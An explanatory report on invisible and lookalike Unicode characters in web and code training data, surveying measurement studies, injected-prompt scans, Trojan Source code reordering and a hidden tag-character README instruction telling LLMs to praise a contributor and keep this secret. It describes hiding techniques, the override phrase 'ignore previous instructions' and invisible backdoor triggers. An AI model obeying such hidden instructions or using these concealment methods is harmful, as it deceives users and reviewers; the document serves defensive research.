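# Invisible and deceptive Unicode characters in AI pretraining data

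## The characters and their path from web page to training text

Invisible and deceptive Unicode characters are characters that readers cannot see, that change the display order of other characters, or that look like different characters. Most have ordinary uses in spelling, page layout and emoji. Large language models learn to predict text from enormous collections of web pages and source code during pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. The software that prepares these collections reads every character in a file, including those a person viewing the same page would miss.

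### Code points, bytes and categories

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software now follows, gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, where A to F stand for ten to fifteen). The small letter a is number 97, or 61 in hexadecimal, so *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a paper on software for comparing transcriptions, writes it as U+0061. Code points run up to U+10FFFF, enough for more than a million characters.

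UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, stores each code point as one to four bytes. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation marks, known together as ASCII, take one byte each. Code points from U+0080 to U+07FF take two bytes, those from there up to U+FFFF take three, and the rest take four. In examples from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, the letter M (U+004D) becomes the byte 4D and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) becomes D0 B0. Because the mapping is one-to-one, two characters that look identical on screen still have different bytes.

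The Unicode Consortium also gives every code point exactly one general category, a two-letter label whose first letter names a broad class and whose second letter names a subclass. Lu is an uppercase letter, Nd a decimal digit, Mn a nonspacing mark such as an accent, and Cf a format character, which usually affects how software lays out the text around it. The zero-width characters, directional controls and tag characters in the table below are all Cf. However, Cf also includes some visible characters, such as the Arabic year sign (U+0601), and excludes variation selectors, which are invisible but belong to Mn. Anyone who counts or deletes only Cf characters will therefore miss the variation selectors and catch a few visible signs. A separate Unicode property, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, is closer to the everyday idea of invisibility because it marks characters that should show nothing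 on screen when a program does not support them.

| Class | Main code points | General category | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | U+200B, U+200C, U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | Cf | 3 |
| Directional controls | U+061C, U+200E, U+200F, U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Cf | 3 (U+061C: 2) |
| Tag characters | U+E0001, U+E0020 to U+E007F | Cf | 4 |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Mn | 3 or 4 |
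| Confusables | Thousands, across many scripts | Mostly letters | 1 to 4 |

### Zero-width characters

The zero-width space (U+200B) marks where a word ends or a line may break in languages written without visible spaces between words. The Unicode Standard's chapter *Special Areas and Format Characters* lists Thai, Myanmar, Khmer and Japanese as examples.

The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and the zero-width joiner (U+200D) control how neighbouring letters connect. In the Arabic script, the non-joiner separates two letters that would otherwise join. Persian spelling relies on it, so a program that strips it can change a word's meaning. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a string of six Persian letters that means "names", but means "a letter" with a non-joiner between the fourth and the fifth. The joiner affects how letters connect in South Asian scripts,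 and the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" displays incorrectly without it. It also combines emoji. A family emoji is a sequence of individual people with joiners between them, and the example in UnicodeFYI's *Emoji Sequences* starts with a man (U+1F468) and a joiner.

Some zero-width characters get into a text without anyone typing them. U+FEFF is used as the byte order mark, which appears at the start of a file and helps software recognise the encoding. If someone joins two files without removing the second file's mark, it ends up in the middle of the combined text. Software cannot always delete it safely there, because U+FEFF also has an older use, which is to prevent a line break between the characters on either side. The word joiner (U+2060) has since replaced it for that purpose.

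### Directional controls

Arabic and Hebrew are written from right to left, but a sentence in either may contain an English name, which is written from left to right. The file stores the characters in the order people read them. The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm then determines their order on screen, based on the direction Unicode assigns to each character. Where the result is ambiguous or unwanted, a writer can correct it with one of twelve invisible control characters.

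Three of the twelve (U+200E, U+200F and U+061C) are marks that behave like an invisible letter with a fixed direction. The others work in pairs, with an opening and a closing character, and their effects end no later than the paragraph does. An embedding sets the direction of the passage inside it. An isolate does the same but also keeps the passage from affecting the order of the text around it. An override forces every enclosed character into one direction, regardless of its usual direction, so it can make a line of English appear in a different order from the one stored in the file. A language model receives the stored order.

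Cutting or pasting part of a sentence can easily leave an opening control without its closing control. According to the Unicode Consortium, editing software often doesn't repair the pair, or repairs it incorrectly.

### Tag characters

The 97 tag characters come from a scheme for labelling the language of plain text. Nearly all of them are invisible counterparts of ASCII characters. The Consortium deprecated them in version 5.1 of the standard, after the scheme proved complicated and unnecessary, and restored all but one in versions 8.0 and 9.0 for use in emoji.

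Tag characters are now used to spell out certain flags. The emoji for the flag of England consists of a black flag (U+1F3F4), the tag characters for g, b, e, n and g, and a closing cancel tag (U+E007F), for a total of seven code points and 28 bytes. England, Scotland and Wales were the first three to get such sequences. Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* explains that users pick the flag from the emoji keyboard and never see the codes.

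Each tag character that mirrors an ASCII character has a code point E0000 (hexadecimal) higher. The letter R is U+0052, so its tag version is U+E0052. In UTF-8, the visible R is the single byte 52, while the tag version takes four bytes. To produce those bytes, E0052 is written as 21 binary digits, which are split into groups of three, six, six and six. The fixed prefix 11110 goes before the first group, and 10 goes before each of the others.

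| Step | First byte | Second byte | Third byte | Fourth byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of E0052 | 011 | 100000 | 000001 | 010010 |
| With prefix | 11110011 | 10100000 | 10000001 | 10010010 |
| In hexadecimal | F3 | A0 | 81 | 92 |

A program that searches a file for the byte 52 will not find this R, and a person looking at the screen will not see it. But its code point differs from that of an ordinary R by a fixed offset, so software can recover either letter from the other by adding or subtracting that offset.

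### Variation selectors

A variation selector follows a character and specifies which form of it to display. U+FE0F selects the colourful emoji version of a symbol that also has a plain text version. Other selectors choose between forms of a Chinese character, which matters for personal names and old texts. The standard defines 1,002 such sequences for one group of Chinese characters alone, because normalisation would otherwise erase the difference between each of them and its modern equivalent.

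Selectors only work in combinations that the Consortium has put on one of three official lists. Anywhere else, such as after an ordinary English letter, a selector doesn't change how the text looks, but it stays in the file.

### Confusables

A confusable is a visible character that readers mistake for another. In most fonts, the Cyrillic а (U+0430) looks like the Latin a (U+0061), and the Greek omicron looks like the Latin o. These letters are ordinary in Russian and Greek text, but they cause problems when they replace their Latin lookalikes. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter in place of each a. A check for mixed scripts would catch that, but it would miss "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, because all the letters would belong to one script.

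The Consortium publishes two lists of such characters. The larger, confusables.txt, maps about 6,565 characters to their visual equivalents, by the count of the blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The smaller, intentional.txt, holds characters that a type designer would probably draw identically on purpose. To compare two strings, software deletes the default-ignorable characters from both, replaces every remaining character with the representative of its lookalike group, and checks whether the results match. (The full method also takes account of right-to-left display.)

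The test flags many legitimate words because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other. The Consortium also warns against using the replacements to rewrite text, since the output mixes scripts. The test misses some lookalikes too. paultendo's *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* reports a scan of 23,317 characters across 230 fonts that found 793 Latin lookalikes missing from the file. Nearly half were vertical strokes from obscure scripts, so the practical loss is probably smaller than the figure suggests.

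### Normalisation

Unicode sometimes has more than one way to write the same character, and normalisation converts them all to one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, two of which are common in text processing. These two break characters into their parts, sort any accents into a fixed order and put the parts back together.

NFC merges only sequences that should always look the same. For example, the letter C followed by a separate cedilla (U+0043, U+0327) becomes the single character Ç (U+00C7). NFKC also replaces variant forms of characters, so the ligature ﬁ (U+FB01), which NFC leaves alone, becomes the two letters f and i. NFKC loses information when it turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, which can change the meaning of a formula. The Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text.

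NFC and NFKC both leave zero-width characters, directional controls, tag characters and variation selectors unchanged, because Unicode defines no replacement for them. Cyrillic а also stays Cyrillic. Moe and Roald describe confusables as characters that normalisation cannot bring to the same code point. That holds for lookalike letters from different alphabets, but normalisation and confusables.txt cover some of the same characters and sometimes conflict. For example, NFKC turns the long s of old printing (ſ) into an s, while confusables.txt pairs it with f.

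### From crawl to training

A web page becomes training text in several steps, whose order and details vary between projects. A crawler downloads the page as HTML, which may contain an invisible character directly or as a numeric code (8203 for the zero-width space) that a browser converts to the character. Text extraction keeps the prose, discards the menus and markup, and normally converts these codes too. Filters drop low-quality pages and pages in unwanted languages, and some also rewrite or delete particular characters. Deduplication removes repeated pages and passages, but two copies that differ by one invisible character no longer match exactly. Tokenisation cuts the remaining text into the numbered units that a model processes, and training adjusts the model to predict them. The invisible or confusable characters left in the corpus after extraction and cleaning are its residue.

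### Hidden instructions and triggers

Invisible characters left in web text raise one concern when an assistant reads them in use and another when a model is trained on them. A hidden instruction is text that people cannot see but that is meant to direct a model. Someone might write a command in tag characters on a web page, and an assistant that opens the page for a user might obey. This can happen even if the page was not in the assistant's training data, provided the model has learned from some source to read such characters and treat them as a request. If the same page appears in pretraining data, the model does not carry out the command during training and only learns to predict the page's characters.

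A trigger, by contrast, is a pattern that changes a model's behaviour because the training data paired the pattern with that behaviour. The pattern itself can be meaningless. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) built a harmless version to help authors find out whether a model had learned from their work. They inserted random invisible sequences into documents, each with a "cue" part and a "reply" part. They then fine-tuned two open models, that is, trained them further on smaller collections of text that included those documents. When they later prompted a model with a cue, it often produced the matching reply, even though the cue encoded no words or instructions.

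So the two worries call for different evidence. To test the worry about hidden instructions, researchers can give a finished model invisible text and see whether it complies. For triggers, they have to show that the pattern survives cleaning and appears often enough in the training data for the model to learn the pairing.

### Invisible to whom, and why it is there

Whether a character is invisible depends on the font and the program. The Unicode Standard recommends that software show nothing for an unsupported variation selector, but it allows a "Show Hidden" mode that displays one, and some code editors highlight suspicious characters by default. Other software draws an empty box for any character its font lacks. An old phone may show a family emoji as separate people. The soft hyphen (U+00AD) appears only when a word breaks at the end of a line, and the zero-width space can become a visible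 gap when a program spreads letters out to fill a line. Confusable letters may look the same in one font and clearly different in another.

An invisible character does not prove that anyone meant to deceive, since Persian spelling, the flag of Wales and a carelessly joined file all produce them. The neighbouring characters are a better guide to intent. The Unicode Consortium advises that software accepting joiners and non-joiners in identifiers, such as account names and variable names, allow them only where they normally affect how a word looks, for example between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect. A non-joiner in the middle of an English word serves no such purpose. A run of tag characters with no black flag in front of it is even odder, because tag characters have no other current use in the standard. Even that can have an innocent cause, such as an editing program that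 deleted the flag but left its tags, or an author who marked the text to trace copies of it.

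## How much has been found in web text

Most public collections of web text for training language models come from Common Crawl, a free archive of crawled pages. No known paper on FineWeb, C4, Dolma, HPLT or mC4, five of the best-known collections, gives a figure for the zero-width spaces, directional controls or tag characters in the text. However, *FineFreq* (Xu, 2025) counted every character in the English collection FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb2, and released the raw counts as a dataset.

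### What the character tables can show

FineFreq covers 96.58 trillion characters in more than 1,900 languages, from pages that Common Crawl collected between 2013 and 2025. Each language has a table with one row per character, giving its Unicode name, general category, total count and yearly counts. Xu's paper discusses common letters and Chinese characters but gives no figures for invisible characters, and nobody appears to have published an analysis of their rows.

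Before counting, Xu applied NFKC and deleted the control characters from U+0000 to U+001F and from U+007F to U+009F. Neither step affects format characters or variation selectors, so their totals should be intact. But NFKC turns styled letters, such as the mathematical bold alphabet, into plain ones, so the styled letters are missing from the counts. Xu also started from text that FineWeb's developers had already extracted, filtered and deduplicated, so the totals don't show how many of these characters were in the original pages.

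The English table alone covers 81.1 trillion characters. It has rows for 69,211 different characters, far more than English spelling needs. Even a character that appeared only once per billion would occur about 81,000 times. The yearly columns could also show whether tag characters became more common after security researchers began writing about them.

The tables don't show how many documents contain a character or which characters appear next to it. So a reader can't tell whether a Cyrillic а in the English table comes from a quoted Russian name or a disguised "paypal", or whether a zero-width joiner is part of a family emoji or serves no purpose inside a word.

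A second public table, DeepGHS's *cc100_char_freq* (2024), covers CC-100, a corpus in more than 100 languages. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, CC-100 comes from Common Crawl's 2018 snapshots. Those pages predate today's AI assistants, so they could serve as a baseline for uses of invisible characters unrelated to instructing an assistant.

Other studies of training corpora measured broader properties. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on a large collection of open data, reports the shares of letters and digits, whitespace and uppercase letters in a sample of 300,000 documents. Invisible characters fall into the remainder, together with all the punctuation. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked at the rarest words in several corpora and found many in decorative Unicode letters, such as white capitals on black squares. A common word with an invisible character inside it would probably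 also show up as a rare word, so such lists are a promising place to look for examples. They are also very long. OpenWebText, the smallest corpus in that study, has more than 88 million distinct words. (A count of README files on GitHub exists too, but it describes code repositories.)

Evidence from tokenisers also fits with tag characters being very rare in ordinary text, though it can't rule them out. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 540 MB of public text in 33 languages, including samples of FineWeb and FineWeb2, through the tokenisers of three AI models. When a tokeniser has no unit for a character, it can fall back on the character's individual UTF-8 bytes, and they counted how often each byte appeared alone. F3, the first byte of every tag character, never did. The flag of England emoji contains tag characters, so a single one would have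 produced a lone F3 unless the tokeniser had a longer unit joining F3 to the bytes after it. Tokeniser vocabularies are also only indirect evidence of what a corpus contains.

### Searches for injected prompts

Security researchers have instead searched web pages for instructions that attackers or site owners leave for AI systems. In the most detailed search, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) processed 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (site addresses such as www.example.com), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot.

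A single-pass search for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", found 27,860 matches. The phrases came from known attacks and alternative wordings of them. Many matches were harmless, such as tutorials that quote an attack, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and checked them. They confirmed 12,075 injected prompts on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

That is about 8 pages in every million and 11 hosts in every million. There are far fewer hosts than pages because one site operator can put the same prompt on thousands of pages. Not all of these prompts could enter training data, because at least 5,408 were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page, and text extraction normally works on the page itself. The prompts tend to stay online. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive and found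 a prompt on 66% of those available from a year earlier. A page that keeps its prompt that long has several chances to enter a corpus that combines many crawls.

None of these figures covers instructions written in invisible characters, because the search compares stored characters. Tag characters have different code points from the letters they mirror, so a page could contain a complete instruction in them without matching any of the 3,963 phrases. A single zero-width space inside a phrase, or one Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, would also prevent a match. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss obfuscated prompts.

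The researchers studied how pages conceal the prompts the search had found. They added 3,312 confirmed prompts from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers. They then loaded the pages in a browser, looked for each prompt and checked whether a visitor could see it. Of the 4,608 prompts in ordinary page elements, 2,703 were hidden and only 236 were visible. Most of the rest were no longer on the page.

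| How the page hides the text | Injected prompts |
|---|---|
| Text colour close to the background colour | 2,397 |
| Another element covers the text | 1,860 |
| Text lies outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Extremely small font | 1,358 |
| Element no more than one pixel wide or high | 851 |
| Display or visibility switched off | 281 |
| Clipping or masking | 108 |
| Text placed behind other layers | 29 |
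| Full transparency | 20 |
| Text shifted far off the screen | 20 |

Many prompts combine several methods, so the rows overlap. Every method on the list hides ordinary letters by changing how the browser displays them. The browser check covered only prompts that matched a phrase in ordinary letters, so invisible characters could not appear on the list, and their absence is not evidence that nobody uses them.

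Text extraction can also expose text hidden by display tricks, such as white letters on a white background, because it removes the styling. Invisible characters, such as tag characters, stay invisible. To measure one effect of removing the styling, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages with injected prompts. The models followed the prompt in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the HTML. Part of that difference may arise because the HTML was too long for some models to process.

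Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI", had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. The scan found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and messages meant to keep AI systems away. A few prompts were written to steal data or delete a user's files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't report the number of cases or the share of pages, so the increase could be from a very small base.

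Google's method can also miss instructions written in invisible characters. Gemini might have detected an instruction in tag characters, but it only received pages that had already matched a phrase, and Google described no separate search for invisible characters. Both scans provide a minimum for the number of injected prompts in ordinary letters, but neither is evidence that the number in invisible characters is high or low.

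### Lookalike letters in posts and scanned documents

Lookalike letters, or homoglyphs, distort word counts in the text collections that linguists build for research. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) examined all 6,163 Instagram posts that 13 fashion brands published in 2022. The posts contained 899 homoglyphs among 199,666 words and other tokens, or about 4.5 per thousand tokens.

One brand, Forever 21, accounted for 765 of the 899. Without it, the rate falls to about 0.8 per thousand, and DKNY had none. The average for the whole collection therefore describes nearly every brand poorly.

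Di Cristofaro also defines homoglyphs somewhat differently from the Unicode lists of confusables. The study counted characters that NFKC converts to a standard form, such as the decorative letters that brands use for emphasis. It left out lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic а, on the grounds that they mislead only the human eye. Some of the variation it found was clearly accidental. The name Chloé appeared in the posts with a single character é 256 times, and with an e and a separate accent 11 times. The study is good evidence that brands use styled letters on social media, but it doesn't measure how often people disguise words with letters from another alphabet.

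Accidental mixing of alphabets is common in languages that use two. Uzbek is moving from Cyrillic to Latin, and official documents often contain both. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) examines what happens when software converts scans of such documents into text. The Cyrillic е and the Latin e look the same, so the software may choose the wrong one.

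Ochilov and colleagues classified by hand 359 errors in 5,204 lines of scanned text, all involving letters from the wrong alphabet. In 184 cases a single letter was wrong, in 143 several letters of a word were wrong, and in 32 the whole word was in the wrong alphabet. Errors were almost five times as dense on pages with both alphabets as on pages with one. The text came from restricted engineering and telecommunications reports, not web pages, so the error rate doesn't carry over to the web. But the same errors can occur whenever someone scans a document in two alphabets and puts the text online.

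### Who puts these characters online

Many invisible characters come from ordinary writing, such as Persian text or text with emoji. Copying and pasting adds more because people copy characters they can't see.

Software adds characters of its own. In samples of code from GitHub, Zhang and colleagues found many control characters between U+0080 and U+009F, which typically appear when a program reads an old Windows file with the wrong encoding. In mathematical web text, they found remnants of an old symbol font. Di Cristofaro found that LancsBox X, a research program for analysing collections of text, had added a zero-width space or a word joiner to a few emoji in its results. Testing counting software on a file known to have no invisible characters, before using it on real data, would show whether it adds any.

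According to Microsoft (2026), spammers have for years used invisible characters (zero-width spaces, non-joiners and soft hyphens) and lookalike characters (homoglyphs) to break up words that filters search for. In September 2026, the company described a phishing campaign that used tag characters instead. Its researchers found the campaign by accident, with a search built to find instructions to AI assistants in email.

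The first version of that search matched every tag character, including those in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. After the researchers excluded these emoji, most of the remaining hits came from email-security software, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding test messages. On February 8, 2026, the search matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and at the peak later that month it matched 2.37 million in a day. Weekday numbers had fallen by about 80% by late March, and the high-volume phase ended in mid-May.

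Finance-themed senders accounted for about 96% of the flagged messages. None of the messages in the sample examined contained hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding" so that filters looking for those words would miss them. Counting every tag character as an attempt to control an AI system would have produced more than a million false positives a day.

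These figures count emails, not web pages. Microsoft doesn't report how many messages it searched, so we can't calculate a rate even for email. Messages like these reach a web corpus only if someone posts them on a site. Spammers who write in forums and comment sections face similar filters and may use the same method, but nobody has published a comparable count for the web.

Publishers have a different motive for inserting invisible characters: to protect their text from AI crawlers. *Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) proposes inserting characters so that an article looks unchanged to human readers but AI agents' summaries of it are disrupted. In tests with agent software, including GitHub Copilot, the method reduced accuracy on later tasks by up to 59.7%. It assumes that the crawler passes the text on without cleaning it. Publishers could also insert Li and colleagues' invisible marks to trace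 copied documents.

Both are research proposals, and neither shows how many publishers do this in practice. Khodayari and colleagues did classify 4,093 of their prompts, on 1,795 hosts, as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted work. But those publishers wrote their warnings in ordinary letters, often in HTTP headers, which is much simpler than adding a carefully chosen sequence of invisible characters.

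### How a proper count would work

Xu processed 57 terabytes of compressed text on a single workstation in several weeks, so computing resources are not the main obstacle. It is harder to decide what to count and to report ordinary spelling separately from everything else.

Counting invisible characters requires a fixed list of code points. Li and colleagues tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and kept 130 that had no visible effect. They wanted characters that could mark documents unobtrusively, so they excluded the directional controls, some of which change the layout. A general count should include those controls, as well as the variation selectors, which belong to a different Unicode category.

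Counting characters by Unicode block, as the text-filtering method *uniblock* (2019) does, is quicker but too coarse. The tag characters have their own block, but the zero-width space shares one with dashes and curly quotation marks, which would far outnumber it.

For each code point, the basic measure is the number of occurrences per million characters:

rate = 1,000,000 × occurrences ÷ total characters

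A rate per million characters makes corpora of different sizes comparable, but it hides clustering. Suppose two collections each have 1,000 documents of 1,000 characters, and each contains 500 zero-width spaces, a rate of 500 per million. In the first, all 500 are in one broken file, while in the second they are spread over 500 documents. Reports should therefore also give the share of documents with at least one occurrence, which is 0.1% in the first collection and 50% in the second. The number of hosts is also useful, since one site's template can put the same character on thousands of pages.

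The rate of invisible characters depends heavily on language. Persian text in FineFreq has 184 billion characters, only 0.2% of the total. If one in every hundred of them were a non-joiner (an invented figure), those 1.84 billion non-joiners alone would produce a rate of 19 per million characters across the entire dataset. Someone who saw only that overall rate might suspect widespread manipulation, although every one of those non-joiners would be correct spelling. Totals for each language make it possible to calculate a separate rate for each. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) gives these totals for both characters and documents, including 455 billion characters in 90.5 million documents for Iranian Persian.

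Within each language, researchers should use the neighbouring characters to separate normal uses, such as a joiner between two emoji, from the rest. Microsoft's experience suggests that many of the remaining occurrences will also be harmless, so someone has to read a random sample of them and report how many were deceptive.

Confusables need a different approach because each character is normal in its own alphabet. The usual test looks for words that mix scripts, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter. Ochilov and colleagues point out that mixed strings are ordinary in Uzbek, so the test raises false alarms there. It also misses words that have switched alphabets completely, which made up 32 of their 359 errors. Finding those would require comparing each word with a dictionary in the other alphabet.

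Even with a low false-alarm rate, most of the documents a test flags can be harmless. Suppose 10 documents in a million contain deceptive lookalikes, and a test finds all 10 but also flags one in a thousand harmless documents. The test would flag about 1,010 documents, and only about 1% of them would be deceptive.

Anyone counting these characters should also test their method on real text, not only on examples they made themselves. A simple rule-based program tested by Ochilov and colleagues corrected 99.3% of the lookalikes in artificial errors but only 7.2% of those in real scans.

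### What it would mean to find none

Tag characters outside flags may be so rare that a search of a large sample finds none. That would not prove that the web has none, but it would set a limit on how common they can be. If a share p of all documents contains them, the chance that n randomly chosen documents all lack them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing is the one for which

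(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the true share when a search of n documents finds nothing, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*What's in the Box?* (2021) looked for hate speech and sexual content in a random 1% of the files in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2020, which came to 5,835,339 pages after filtering by language. If someone searched those pages for tag characters outside flags and found none, the upper bound on their rate would be 3 ÷ 5,835,339, or about one page in 1.9 million. The full snapshot had 2.6 billion pages, so if the rest resembled the sample, up to about 1,300 pages could still contain them. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured for prompts in ordinary letters, a sample of this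 size would contain about 47 pages with such prompts.

The rule assumes that the search detects every case. If it detects only half, the bound doubles. The rule also assumes that the documents are independent, but pages from one site share templates, authors and software. In the extreme case where every page on a site is alike, the effective sample size is the number of sites. If the 5.8 million pages came from 200,000 sites, for example, finding nothing would only show that fewer than about one site in 67,000 has such characters.

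## How much has been found in source code

Security researchers have counted invisible characters in source code more directly than anyone has in web text, because these characters can disguise what a program does. They have searched code changes, software packages and project documentation, and nearly everything they found was harmless. The main exception is a malware campaign called GlassWorm.

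### How reordered code deceives a reviewer

Programmers usually read each other's changes on screen before accepting them. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, reads the characters in the order the file stores them. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson showed how directional control characters can make the code on screen differ from the code the compiler reads. They published the attack in November 2021, after giving software makers 99 days to prepare.

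Most compilers reject a control character in the middle of a command, but they skip comments (notes for human readers) and accept almost any character inside a string (text in quotation marks). The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm ignores where a comment or string ends, so control characters inside one can make part of it appear to be outside.

A right-to-left override around the letters abc displays them as cba, which a reviewer would notice. Nested isolates avoid this reversal because each inner isolate moves as a single block. If abc and def each have their own left-to-right isolate, and a right-to-left isolate encloses both, the screen shows def followed by abc. An attacker can use this to reorder the readable pieces of a line so that it displays as different code that still looks valid.

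The table simplifies an example from *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), published by the Rust programming language's Security Response WG. "[controls]" stands for several invisible characters.

| Version | Line of code |
|---|---|
| Stored in the file | `if access_level != "user [controls] // Check if admin [controls]" {` |
| Shown on screen | `if access_level != "user" { // Check if admin` |

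In Rust, `!=` means "is not equal to" and two slashes start a comment. A reviewer sees a test that keeps ordinary users out, followed by a comment. But in the stored line, the closing quotation mark comes after "Check if admin", so the apparent comment is part of the string that the program compares with the access level. Nobody has that access level, so the test lets everyone in.

Boucher and Anderson call this a stretched string. In another version, a line that looks like working code is part of a comment and never runs. In a third, what looks like a comment contains a real command that ends a function early. Boucher and Anderson built working demonstrations in 12 languages, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python.

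In tests of other deceptive characters, a function whose name contained a Cyrillic Н in place of a Latin H could pass for the original function in 10 of the 12 languages, although some compilers gave an error or a warning. Nearly all the compilers rejected zero-width characters in function names, so in code that compiles, most zero-width characters are probably in comments and strings.

A language model, like a compiler, receives the characters in their stored order, so the deception works on people, including anyone who inspects the training data on a screen.

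### Searches of GitHub and Rust packages

Boucher and Anderson wanted to know whether anyone had used the technique before they published it. The code-hosting site GitHub ran their search on all public commits (saved sets of changes) from January to mid-October 2021, excluding markup languages. The search matched comments and strings in which a directional control had no matching closing control. It returned 7,444 commits out of more than a billion, or about seven per million. These commits corresponded to 2,096 different files that were still public that October.

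False alarms made up 98.8% of the results. They included controls at the start of file paths, malformed strings in right-to-left languages, and templates for translated messages. Boucher and Anderson suspect that programming tools inserted most of these controls automatically.

The other 1.2% used techniques similar to those in the paper. That is about 25 files, if the share applies to files. One was a test example in Slither, a program that checks blockchain contracts for such tricks. Some JavaScript programmers had used control characters to make their code hard to read, and other programs generated disguised file names. Two recipients of the confidential warning had been experimenting in public. None of the paper's examples is an attempt to get a vulnerability past a project's reviewers.

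The search covered only unpaired directional controls. It would miss correctly paired controls in Arabic or Hebrew comments, so directional controls overall must be more common than seven per million commits.

The Rust team searched every version of every package published on crates.io, Rust's package registry, up to October 17, 2021. Only five packages contained any of the nine text-direction controls that open or close a passage, and none of those uses was malicious. The team's advisory doesn't give the total number of packages, so the rate can't be calculated from it.

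Wilk (2021) asked on the oss-sec security mailing list whether Rust's developers had meant to leave out the remaining directional controls. These are three single marks that don't enclose a passage and so can't move one as a block.

### Hidden text in two million READMEs

The main recent measurement comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), which looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but that AI coding agents receive. To measure invisible characters and other methods of hiding text, Nakibly and Babo downloaded the README, a project's introductory page, from each of the two million repositories with the most stars (a mark of approval from users) in June 2026.

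They first searched a month of other GitHub text for 3,721 phrases, much as Khodayari and colleagues did on the web. Of the 123 candidates left after some filtering, 116 were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing attacks. For the main study, they searched for hidden text rather than set phrases, which also finds instructions in unexpected wording or other languages.

| Hiding method | READMEs with it | Hidden regions | READMEs with hidden text aimed at AI |
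|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | 88,983 | 322,890 | 105 |
| Page styling (CSS) | 14,275 | 35,219 | 1 |
| Invisible Unicode | 1,777 | 1,797 | 1 |
| White text in formulas | 29 | 319 | 0 |
| Any method | 102,355 | 360,225 | 107 |

An HTML comment is a note in a page's source that a browser never displays. Some READMEs use more than one method, so the entries in the second column add up to more than the total shown.

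Of the two million READMEs, 1,777 (0.09%) contain invisible Unicode. The detector counted tag characters, zero-width characters inside words or in runs, directional overrides, and clusters of the variation selectors from U+E0100 to U+E01EF.

A language model screened the text hidden by the other three methods. It could not judge encoded messages from the raw invisible characters, so Nakibly and Babo decoded all 1,797 regions by hand. Almost all were legitimate, including emoji and flags, Persian and Arabic non-joiners, sequences that select a character's form, and leftovers from copying and pasting.

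A few regions did contain hidden messages. Some were demonstrations in repositories about testing the security of AI systems. Others were copies of one well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Programs that compile lists of recommended projects had copied it from repository descriptions, which is how one author's invisible text can spread to many pages. The people who publish those lists may not know it is there.

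Only one region was an instruction to agents reading the README. It was written in tag characters and told "LLMs, especially copilot" to praise every commit by a named contributor, address the repository's author by an honorific title, and keep the instructions secret. Nakibly and Babo classed it as an attempt to steer what an AI writes, not as an attack. They found attacks in four READMEs, but none of the attacks used invisible Unicode.

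One case in two million is a rate of 0.5 per million, but a count of one leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that a collection of this size would contain λ such READMEs on average, and that they occur independently. The lower end of the 95% interval is the λ at which the chance of finding at least one is only 2.5%:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.0253

The upper end is the λ at which the chance of finding no more than one is only 2.5%:

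e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing both bounds by two million gives an interval from about 0.013 to 2.8 per million, a 220-fold range. The estimate applies only to repositories like the ones in the study, which were unusually popular, and only to text the detector could recognise.

To check less popular projects, Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created between October 16 and 22, 2026, regardless of stars. They reviewed 587 invisible-Unicode hits and found no instructions to AI agents. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such instructions is 12 per million READMEs, so this smaller sample can't show whether new repositories differ from popular ones. The scan produced about 2.6 times as many hits per README as the main study, but Nakibly and Babo don't explain why.

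### What the README count leaves out

The share of READMEs with any invisible character could be well above 0.09%, because the detector ignored lone zero-width characters outside words, such as a byte order mark at the start of a file.

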